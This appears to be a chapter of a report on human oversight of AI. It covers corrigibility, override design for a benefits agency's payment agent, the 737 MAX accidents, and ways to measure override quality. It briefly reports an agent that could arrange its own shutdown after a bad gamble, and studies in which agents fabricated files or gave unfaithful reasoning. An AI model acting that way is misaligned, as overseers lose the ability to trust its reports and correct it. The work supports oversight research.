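Second, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button, which can give it a reason to have itself shut down after a bad outcome. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 points to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values the plan at 10 even though the coin is no more likely to land heads. An agent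 with more options could take reckless gambles and have itself shut down whenever they failed.

Later researchers have tried to repair these defects. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to alter an agent's goal that meets four of the five requirements Soares and colleagues set for a solution. An extension addresses the fifth, that new agents must also obey shutdown commands. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options, and proves corrigibility within a version of the off-switch game. Such methods can reduce performance. For example, Thorstad discusses agents trained to have no preference about how long they run, which choose at random between a short run and a longer one in which they could achieve more.

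Carey would make shutdown depend on as little of the system as possible. A small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, would override the system's actions even if the system's goals or beliefs were badly wrong. The system would also need to have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. At the agency, the gate in the payment system can serve as the module. The agency cannot yet be sure that the agent has the right incentives, so it should also ensure that caseworkers see more than the agent's own account of a case.

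## What an operator needs in order to use an override

A working Case Hold button protects nobody if the caseworker doesn't press it when needed. The caseworker may have gone home, see only the agent's summary of the file, be too tired to notice a second wage entry, or stand to lose a bonus by pressing the button.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it through), and intentions that fit the role. Oversight fails if any of these is missing, but how much of each a person needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button. An admissions committee using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need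 to be able to disregard a ranking and report the fault.

The table applies the conditions to Case Hold.

| Condition | The interface supplies | The job supplies | The organisation supplies | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A control that reaches the payment system | Working hours before the batch runs | Permission to hold a case alone | A dead button; an empty office |
| Information | The original wage record beside the recommendation | Time to call the employer | Staff who know the wage rules | A summary that omits the second entry |
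| Self-control | Few unnecessary prompts | Breaks and varied work | Enough staff to allow both | Exhaustion; monotony |
| Intentions | Equal effort for approving and holding | No second role that conflicts with the first | Targets that reward careful review | Quotas; fear of blame |

### Power to change the outcome

Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-option" for a choice that makes no real difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or making a decision that the workplace ignores by default. An option can be unattractive and still be real. For example, a caseworker who has to wake the duty manager at midnight can change the outcome, though many would hesitate to call.

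Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, lists what an interface needs if people are to intervene successfully. For Case Hold, the requirements would mean the following:

- The screen shows what a hold will do before the caseworker chooses it, and what it has done afterwards. "Friday's payment will go out" is more useful than "status updated".
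- The caseworker does not have to remember the earlier state of the file. If the claimant already had an €80 deduction, the screen still shows it when the hold ends.
- Everyone affected can see when the hold starts and ends, and who controls the case in between. A team leader who opens the file can tell that the system will not act on it.
- The button is as quick to find and use as an emergency stop.
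- The caseworker can end the hold quickly and undo its effects.
- The system records each hold with the caseworker's reason, so that colleagues can discuss it and engineers can fix the cause.
- The caseworker can choose what to correct: the wage data, the system's decision or the action that follows.

Herrmann derived the list from general design rules and examples, and acknowledges that no empirical study supports it yet. Herrmann also did not find a complete interface of this kind in use. The list is a sensible checklist, but nobody has shown that meeting it helps people stop more errors.

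Herrmann also wants every intervention to be temporary. Some lorry drivers switch off automatic braking near motorway junctions, where cars cutting in can trigger it unnecessarily, and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time and signals when it is working again. Turning back on automatically suits a safety device, because its safe state is "on". If a hold expired in the same way, the claimant would go back in the batch, so Case Hold should only remind the caseworker when its ten days are up.

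### Time to act

A person who overrides a system has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. All four steps must fit before the commitment point:

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> ≤ staffed time before the commitment point.

The right-hand side counts only the time when somebody with the power to act is at work. Suppose the agency abolishes its late shift, so that every caseworker leaves at 17:30. If the system flags a case at 18:00 and the batch starts at 02:00, no caseworker is at work during the eight hours in between. The first arrives at 08:00, six hours after the batch starts, so better training and a better screen would make no difference.

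An earlier flag may not leave enough time either. If the system flags 30 cases at 16:30, three caseworkers who spend ten minutes on each can finish 18 before they go home at 17:30. Some of those will take longer because the caseworkers can't reach the employer's payroll office after it closes at 17:00. A time limit based on the average case is too short for many of the cases that most need checking.

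The agency could produce its list by noon, bring back the late shift, or run the batch at 14:00. Moving the batch may be cheapest, and staff would also be present when something went wrong.

A safe default can partly make up for a lack of time. Under the specification for Case Hold, a selected case that nobody has opened stays out of that night's batch, so a selected claimant flagged at 18:00 is still paid. But if a caseworker opens a file at 17:25, fails to reach the employer and goes home, the default no longer protects the claimant. The default should apply until somebody has decided the case. Even then, it would not protect the 8,000 people a month whose cases the agency does not select for review.

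### The Boeing 737 MAX

One crew landed safely after using the documented override on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, but another used it and still crashed. The automation was conventional software, not AI, but its failure put the pilots in the same position as anyone who must take over from a machine within seconds.

The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It did this by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. If the pilots corrected the tilt with the electric switches on their control wheels, MCAS could tilt the stabiliser again five seconds later.

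*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Pilots had to hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, and set two switches to "cutout". They then had to adjust, or *trim*, the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor from both MCAS and the pilots' own electric controls, so using the override also removed the easiest way to correct what MCAS had already done.

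Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. Federal guidelines allowed four seconds for the response, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), as quoted in Business Jet Traveler. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". According to CBS News, six internal reports noted this outcome, but Boeing never told the regulator or the airlines. Although this was only one pilot's time, it showed that Boeing could not count on a response within four seconds.

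Boeing's safety tests also made the problem easier to recognise than it would be in flight. According to the NTSB, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault that might cause the movement. On a real flight, the same fault set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crew had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

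In October 2018, the captain of a Lion Air flight used the cutout switches, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew used electric trim to counter more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the switches, which cut power to the trim motor. MCAS had twice pushed the nose down, and the captain had only partly corrected this with electric trim. The aircraft was still out of trim when the power was cut, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the column to fly level. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) contains a transcript of the cockpit recording. According to the summary in AeroInside's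 *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, both pilots strained to move the trim wheel and said it was not working.

Pilots turn the wheel by hand to move the stabiliser against the force of the air on the tail. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* describes French investigators' finding that excessive speed and insufficient trim together had made the forces on the column and wheel unmanageable. The flight data showed two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

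Investigators disagreed about who was to blame. The Ethiopian report faulted Boeing for failing to give crews procedures for MCAS. The French investigators criticised the captain for not reducing thrust and the airline for distributing new instructions through an electronic system that could not check whether pilots had understood them. These explanations are compatible, and both suggest that the override had its own commitment point. The crew could trim by hand only while the forces on the wheel were manageable, and the procedure gave them no easy way to recover once the forces became too great.

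Batch Stop could create the same problem for the benefits agency. If pressing the button at 02:07 froze the whole payment system, it would prevent further wrong suspensions but also block Payment Restore for everyone the batch had already suspended. The duty manager needs a control that stops suspensions without disabling Payment Restore.

### Access to the relevant information

The 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning did not work on about 80% of the fleet, according to Business Jet Traveler. The crews got many alerts caused by the faulty sensor but had no simple way to compare it with the working one.

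A caseworker who reads only the agent's summary has a similar problem. If the agent has counted the same month's wages twice, its recommendation and its summary both contain the mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. Suppose the summary repeats the agent's mistake in 90 of 100 wrong suspensions. A caseworker who relies on summaries can then catch at most ten of them, however carefully they read.

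The agent may also misrepresent its own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which agents fabricated files, replaced sources they could not reach, or gave reasoning that did not reflect why they acted. The paper recommends checking an agent's summaries against its raw activity logs. A summary can be wrong even when the agent does not intend to deceive, because the agent may have misread the record.

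The original wage record would show the caseworker both entries, but it might not show whether they are a duplicate or two genuine payments, because it would include any mistake the employer made. A payslip, a bank statement or a call to the payroll office could settle that. The agency should therefore let the caseworker see the record directly and obtain evidence from outside it. Software that the agent cannot change should fetch the record. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input, so a provider could follow the article's list and still hide the wage entries.

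Giving an operator more information does not always help. A caseworker with ten minutes may never reach the second wage entry in a forty-page file. The screen could first show the dates, amounts and employers behind the income figure, with the rest of the file one click away.

Confidence scores can help a caseworker decide which cases to spend time on. But even if a score of 0.9 is accurate, about one in ten cases with that score will be wrong, and the caseworker can't tell from the score which ones or why. Sterz and colleagues report that showing people these scores has had inconsistent benefits.

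A system can also express uncertainty through *conformal prediction*, in which it proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and in some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. At a probability of 95%, though, the right answer could be missing from the set in up to 500 of the agency's 10,000 cases. A set containing only "suspend" and "deduct €80" would mislead the caseworker if the claimant should receive the full payment, so the caseworker must be able to choose an answer outside the set.

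**Explanations** are useful when they lead to something the caseworker can check. If a decision is wrong, "Income is above the limit because of two wage entries for March" directs the caseworker to the entries to check, while "Income is above the limit" only restates the mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader to the system's answer. Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. The agency should use explanations to help caseworkers find evidence and should not count them as evidence.

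The order of information also matters, because people who have seen "suspend" tend to notice facts that fit a suspension. The caseworker could instead see the wage record first and enter a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. According to Sterz and colleagues, making users think first seems to reduce this effect somewhat, although users like the system less.

### Self-control

Self-control in this sense depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. That person may know what to do and have a working stop button, but cannot keep paying attention. Exhaustion or lack of sleep can have the same effect. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex just before a robot injures someone has still exercised self-control, because acting quickly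 does not by itself mean losing it.

A more accurate AI system can make it harder for an operator to stay attentive. A caseworker who spends ten minutes on each file can review 40 in a day. At the assumed error rate of 17.5% for selected cases, about seven of the 40 recommendations are wrong. If engineers reduced the rate to one in 200, the caseworker would see one wrong suspension every five days. Fewer claimants would be at risk, but the caseworker would spend most of the week confirming correct recommendations. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to pay less attention to a reliable system, and a long period without bad consequences can turn this into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

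The agency should not rely on tired caseworkers to notice that they are tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, which still work when a caseworker's judgement has declined. It also suggests occasionally asking caseworkers questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change their minds. If they had to answer that question on all 40 files, they would click through it without thinking. The agency could ask it only when the claimant has no savings, because a mistake does the most harm in those cases.

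Training can help as well. Caseworkers who practise on files with known errors learn that the system fails and what its failures look like. They should also learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.

### Loss of skill

Even a rested and attentive caseworker may gradually lose the ability to judge a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve an agent's work have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives themselves. New staff may never learn these skills. A caseworker hired after the agency adopted the system might never have calculated a claimant's income from a wage record, and would have to learn how during an outage or a dispute.

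The evidence for this is still uneven. The paper cites early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay differs from checking a benefits decision, and lower connectivity does not prove a lasting loss of skill. The paper also relies on developers' reports of feeling distant from code they must review. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must follow and authorise as they happen. This difference makes adaptation harder, but not necessarily impossible.

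Their most direct remedy is regular work without AI. Suppose caseworkers decide 50 of the 2,000 selected cases each month from the original records alone, and each case takes 20 minutes instead of ten. The extra 500 minutes would take the place of 50 ordinary reviews. Those 50 unreviewed cases would contain about nine errors, and caseworkers would have caught five of them. If caseworkers do equally well with and without the system, the practice leads to about five more wrong suspensions a month. The agency could avoid these by paying for another 500 minutes of caseworker time.

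Rotation helps only if some of the tasks exercise the skill that is fading. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a person who always delegates the same narrow task first and so loses the skill for it. If the agency's system reads the wage record before every kind of decision, moving a caseworker from suspensions to fraud referrals gives no practice in reading wage records. The paper offers no sure remedy, because people have good reason to delegate whatever frees the most attention. It expresses the hope that self-reflection will help, but a caseworker who has stopped spotting duplicate entries may not notice the loss. Planting known errors among the files could reveal it.

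Weaker reviewers can also make the system worse. If the agency trains its agent on caseworkers' approvals, and tired caseworkers approve smooth, confident summaries, the agent learns to write more of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them.

### Fitting intentions

An overseer must also want to prevent harm. A racist overseer of a university's admissions tool could use the override to remove strong applicants. More often, an ordinary employee has a second goal that conflicts with oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must keep an AI hiring tool fair while inviting only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable. At the agency, a caseworker whose bonus depended on overpayments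 prevented would lose money by holding suspensions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends giving oversight to someone who does not benefit when the output is approved.

Quotas can have the same effect without any bonus. Suppose a caseworker must finish 40 files a day, and each hold requires a 15-minute report while an approval takes one click. The caseworker notices four of the seven wrong suspensions in a day's files. Reporting them takes an hour, which leaves the caseworker six files short. A caseworker who noticed none of the errors would meet the target. The agency could replace the report with a short reason code, or lower the quota to allow for reporting time.

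Sterz and colleagues suggest that requiring overseers to account for their decisions can make them more attentive. But they also suggest that someone who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand because they lack a good explanation for overriding it. The agency could ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals as well as on holds, so that caseworkers know they might also have to defend agreeing with the system.

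Caseworkers may also approve suspensions to avoid blame. If a caseworker wrongly puts a suspension on hold, there is a record of money the agency should not have paid, with the caseworker's name beside it. If the caseworker approves a wrong suspension, the mistake may look like the system's, or nobody may discover it. If supervisors punish the first mistake and overlook the second, approving is always safer for the caseworker, even when the suspension is almost certainly wrong. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI's result only if their organisation backs them, which requires supervisors to encourage interventions and discuss them with the team.

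Rewarding people for overriding would create the opposite problem. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers in badly designed jobs who override outputs just to feel needed. A bonus for each hold would give caseworkers another reason to override, and some claimants would run up debts as a result. Rewarding caseworkers for checking the evidence, whatever they then decide, would be better.

### Responsibility without control

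When an override fails, the person closest to the machine often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed despite having little control a "moral crumple zone". They protect the system and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash.

Sterz and colleagues give conditions for moral responsibility that help separate fair blame from unfair blame. In their account, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they had the power to change it, knew enough about the situation and had control over their own actions. A caseworker who approved a suspension because the screen hid the second wage entry lacked the necessary knowledge, but one who had the original record and ten free minutes, and never opened it, could have found the entry. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow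 different rules.

After the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots' actions became part of the dispute, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure titled one section of its report "The Pilot Response Blame Game". The NTSB directed its recommendations at the regulator and the design process. It noted that experts generally expect designers to limit the consequences of human error, and asked for tests of how pilots respond when several alerts sound at once. Even if some of the crews' actions were wrong, Boeing should have found out how pilots would react before relying on them to keep passengers safe.

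The same reasoning applies to the case flagged at 18:00. The file may name a caseworker who went home at 17:30, as the rota required, and so had no chance to stop the suspension. The director who abolished the late shift and kept the batch run at 02:00 could have prevented it.

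## How to measure override quality

The *override rate* is the share of outputs that people override. A rise in this rate does not show whether the overrides got better. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers hold 2% of recommended suspensions in May and 6% in June. They may have caught more errors, held more correct suspensions, or received worse recommendations, and the director cannot tell which from the rate alone.

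The override rate reveals little about override quality, as hospital data show. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn that the dose is too high or that the patient is allergic, and the doctor overrides the warning by keeping the order. Much of this software follows fixed rules rather than using AI, but the doctor faces the same choice. According to *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, staff saw 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them.

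A high override rate can mean either that staff ignored good warnings or that the software gave mostly useless ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and it did not fall as the override rate rose. In one study, staff overrode 97% of alerts about patients' kidney function, and 88% of those overrides were appropriate. In another, they overrode 78%, and only 29% were appropriate. Two studies of drug interaction warnings found similar override rates, about 87% and 92%, but experts approved none of the overrides in one and 82% in the other.

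The override rate also depends on how easy it is to override. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54.2% and reminders about 1%. The hospital used different alert levels for different problems, which may explain some of the difference. But the 15-minute hold report described earlier would probably lower the benefits agency's override rate even if the recommendations stayed the same.

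### Recall, precision and false overrides

To judge overrides, the agency has to find out which outputs were wrong. Suppose caseworkers spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen suspensions and override 60. Investigators later establish from payslips that 50 of the 1,000 suspensions were wrong, including 30 of the 60 that the caseworkers overrode.

| | Overridden | Not overridden | Total |
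|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right suspensions | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

- *Override recall* is the share of wrong outputs that people override: 30/50, or 60%.
- *Override precision* is the share of overrides that people made on wrong outputs: 30/60, or 50%.
- The *false override rate* is the share of right outputs that people override: 30/950, or 3.2%.

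The 30 false overrides look serious when measured by precision (50%) but minor when measured by the false override rate (3.2%), because there are 19 right suspensions for every wrong one. If every override reverses the output, 20 wrong suspensions still go ahead and 30 people who should have lost a payment keep it, for a total of 50 errors, the same number the system would have made alone.

An override can also replace one error with another. If a claimant owed nothing and a caseworker changes a wrong suspension to an €80 deduction, override recall counts this as a success, although the claimant still loses money. The agency should therefore also record whether the final decision was right.

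Precision can change when the AI changes, even if caseworkers perform just as well as before. Suppose engineers reduce the number of wrong suspensions from 50 to 5, and caseworkers keep the same recall and false override rate. They would then stop 3 wrong suspensions and about 31 correct ones. Precision would fall to about 9%, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the caseworkers had become less accurate.

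High recall and precision do not prove that people are reading the outputs. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 medication alerts from a Seoul emergency department and judged only 28 of them appropriate. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 inappropriate alerts, so their recall and precision were both 96%. But they overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, a false override rate of 54%. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have had 100% recall and 93% precision. The sample covered 20 distinct alerts that doctors often override, so these figures do not describe the whole hospital.

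Logs can miscount overrides. The computer log listed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden, but the patients' records raised the total to 355, because doctors had often cancelled an order after an alert and then placed it again within 48 hours. The agency's log could overcount overrides by including a hold that a team leader cancelled an hour later.

Because errors are rare, recall is hard to measure precisely. With 30 of 50 errors caught, the caseworkers' long-run recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. In Jarmak's example of a sample with only two defects, a single miss changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who did not answer a lawsuit, the apparent changes in reviewers' recall for several legal requirements were due to one or two cases.

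### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting errors treats wrong suspensions and false overrides as equally bad. Suppose a wrong suspension costs €500 in bank charges, rent arrears and staff time, while a false override, which lets a payment wrongly continue, costs €100 because the agency recovers most of the money. Without review, the 50 wrong suspensions cost €25,000. With review, the 20 that remain cost €10,000 and the 30 false overrides cost €3,000. Review therefore prevents €12,000 of harm, twice the €6,000 cost of the caseworkers' time at €6 a case.

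The two costs might be reversed if the claimants had savings and the wrongly continued payments went to fraudsters abroad. The errors would then cost €5,000 without review and €17,000 with it, so the same 60 overrides would do more harm than good.

A simple rule follows. Each override of a wrong output saves the cost of a missed error, *C*<sub>miss</sub>, and each false override adds *C*<sub>false</sub>. As a group, the overrides do more good than harm if

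precision > *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>miss</sub> + *C*<sub>false</sub>).

Precision has to exceed 17% with the original costs and 83% with the reversed costs. But the rule applies to all 60 overrides together. The caseworkers may have been almost certain about 20 of them and guessing about the other 40, so a precision of 50% does not show that the 40 guesses were worth making.

### Sensitivity and criterion

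*Signal detection theory* distinguishes between how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they override. Suppose each file gives the caseworker some amount of evidence that the suspension is wrong. These amounts form one bell curve for right suspensions and another, further up the scale, for wrong ones. The curves overlap because some right suspensions look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The caseworker overrides whenever the evidence exceeds a certain level.

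*Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the level of evidence at which the caseworker starts to override, measured from halfway between the centres. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to overseers of AI recommendations, and treats rejecting an error as a hit and rejecting a correct answer as a false alarm. The hit rate *H* is therefore the override recall, and the false alarm rate *F* is the false override rate:

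*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. In the agency's trial, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.032) is −1.86, so *d*′ is about 2.1 and *c* is about 0.8.

A *d*′ of zero would mean that caseworkers override right and wrong suspensions equally often. With a *d*′ of 2.1, a caseworker who saw one wrong and one right suspension side by side would pick out the wrong one about 93% of the time. The positive criterion means that caseworkers let a suspension through unless the evidence against it is well past the halfway point.

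The table shows what would happen if the agency's caseworkers kept the same sensitivity but overrode more or less readily. It uses the original costs of €500 and €100.

| Criterion | Wrong suspensions stopped | Right suspensions stopped | Errors in total | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 50 | €25,000 |
| 1.4 | 18 | 7 | 39 | €16,700 |
| 0.8 (the trial) | 30 | 30 | 50 | €13,000 |
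| 0.6 | 34 | 46 | 62 | €12,600 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 99 | 109 | €14,900 |

A criterion of 1.4 gives the fewest errors, but 0.6 gives the lowest cost. The caseworkers in the trial were close to the cheaper setting, although they did nothing to reduce the number of errors. In general, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

*c*\* = (1/*d*′) ln[(right outputs / wrong outputs) × (*C*<sub>false</sub> / *C*<sub>miss</sub>)].

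*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the same kind of choice with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to drive or cycle. Cycling in the rain and driving on a dry day are both mistakes. By the formula, the commuter should drive on weaker signs of rain if rain is common or getting wet would be a serious problem.

An agency can choose a remedy more easily if it measures how well caseworkers spot errors separately from how much evidence they want before they override. *Beyond detection rate* uses signal detection theory to study how attention declines over time. If caseworkers catch fewer errors late in a shift, they may have become worse at spotting them, or they may want more evidence before they act. Breaks could help with the first problem, and less paperwork with the second. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026)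 makes a similar case for separate measurement, since two kinds of AI support can produce equal accuracy while changing how much evidence people demand.

The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. If wrong suspensions vary more than right ones, the calculated *d*′ will change with the criterion even though the caseworker's ability has not. Small samples are also a problem, because a caseworker who catches all five errors in a sample has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total number of errors, giving 5.5/6, or 92%. With so few errors, the correction has a large effect on the result, so the agency should collect more of them before comparing individual caseworkers.

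### From an override to a prevented error

Override recall includes holds that came too late and holds that the batch program never read, so to find how many errors it prevents, the agency has to measure all five links of the override path.

Take referrals to fraud investigators, where the agency requires a person to look at every case. Suppose the chances of the five links, each given that the earlier ones held, are 0.99, 0.60, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.98. The share of errors that the path prevents is

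0.99 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 0.42.

Of 100 wrong referrals, 99 reach a caseworker, who notices about 59 and decides to stop about 53. About 43 of those decisions come before the investigator contacts the employer, and the system carries out 42. Override recall is 53%, but 58 of the wrong referrals still go ahead.

| Link | Chance | Errors prevented if the link fails half as often | Errors prevented if the link never fails |
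|---|---|---|---|
| The case reaches a person | 0.99 | 42.1% | 42.3% |
| The person notices the error | 0.60 | 55.9% | 69.9% |
| The person decides to act | 0.90 | 44.2% | 46.6% |
| The person acts in time | 0.80 | 47.2% | 52.4% |
| The system carries out the override | 0.98 | 42.3% | 42.8% |

A one-percentage-point improvement adds the most when it is made to the weakest link, which is caseworkers noticing errors. That may not be the best repair to make first, though, because better detection could require longer reviews and more staff. The agency could gain about five percentage points just by making investigators wait another day before they call an employer.

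The agency should also check how a repair affects correct outputs. If managers tell caseworkers to be more suspicious, they will catch more errors but also stop more correct referrals. In signal detection terms, this shifts their criterion without changing their sensitivity. A clearer wage record, however, could raise recall without adding false overrides.

For suspensions, the first link is weaker because only 350 of the month's 500 errors reach a caseworker. The earlier budget of 210 prevented errors assumed that every error a caseworker noticed was corrected. If the other links have the chances given in the table, the path would prevent only about 148.

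Data on AI agents show why the later links are worth measuring. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the fault. These figures concern agents checking agents. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it leaves out most runs in which an agent corrected the error in time. The study therefore shows where failed runs went wrong, but not how often a flag leads to a correction.

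### Time, workload and the share of cases needing review

*Time to effect* is the time from the first available evidence of an error to the changed outcome. For a doubled wage entry, the measurement starts when the wage record arrives, even if nobody opens the file until evening. Averages can mislead: if nine holds take effect in 20 minutes and a tenth takes nine hours, the average is 72 minutes, but the tenth claimant may have missed a payment. The agency should report the share of overrides that take effect before the commitment point, and the slowest cases. It should also include errors that nobody overrode, because leaving them out makes the override path look faster than it is.

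Timing each stage separately shows where the delay occurs. If caseworkers open files within an hour and decide within ten minutes, but holds take three hours to reach the payment system, faster caseworkers would help very little.

Workload includes the number of cases each person reviews, the minutes per case and the number of interruptions. A useful summary is review time per error stopped. The trial took 10,000 minutes of review to stop 30 wrong suspensions, or more than five and a half hours each. Under the selective review described earlier, caseworkers spent 20,000 minutes to stop 210, or about an hour and a half each. Reviewers can also get faster by checking less, so an agency should report time alongside recall and false overrides. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, AI help cut review time by 24% to 34% with no sign of lower recall, though the study had few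 defective cases.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports safety, helpfulness and interruptions together for AI agents that operate phone apps. The system carries out low-risk actions automatically and examines the rest more closely, sometimes by asking the user. The user sets a limit on harmful actions, such as 1%. The limit in the formula applies to all proposed actions, including those the system holds back. If the system carries out only half of the proposed actions, a 1% limit would allow up to 2% of those it carries out to be harmful. Anyone who sets such a limit should check which total the percentage refers to.

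The amount of review an AI needs also depends on whether it can identify its own doubtful outputs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold would go to a clinician. If *s* is the share of cases reviewed, *a* the accuracy of the answers accepted without review and *h* the accuracy of the reviewed cases after review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

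*R* = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sh*.

Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of questions correctly. Chatrath and colleagues chose a threshold for each on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 was better at giving low confidence to its wrong answers. The results imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. In a hospital with 10,000 such cases, Claude Sonnet 5 would need 960 fewer reviews.

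No clinician reviewed these cases, however; the study assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct. Claude Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if only 68% were correct, while GPT-5.4 would need 81%. Chatrath and colleagues note that the cases a system passes on may be unusually hard, and if clinicians find them hard too, 90% could be too optimistic. A hospital would have to measure *h* with its own staff before relying on either figure.

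Comparing systems at one reliability target can also mislead, because some systems output only a few confidence levels, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Two other models, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its own answers better. Yet 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because the nearest available threshold gave much more reliability than the target required.

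The formula gives the agency a reliability of 97.1% if caseworkers review a fifth of the suspensions, leave 140 errors among those they review and make no false overrides. A false override rate of 3.2% would add about 52 errors and lower reliability to 96.6%. The AI alone is right 95% of the time.

### Better than the AI alone, or no worse than people alone

Whether 96.6% is good enough depends on the comparison. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible standards for success: people with AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without AI. In the paper's experiment, doctors with a badly malfunctioning AI did better than the AI alone but worse than doctors judging without AI.

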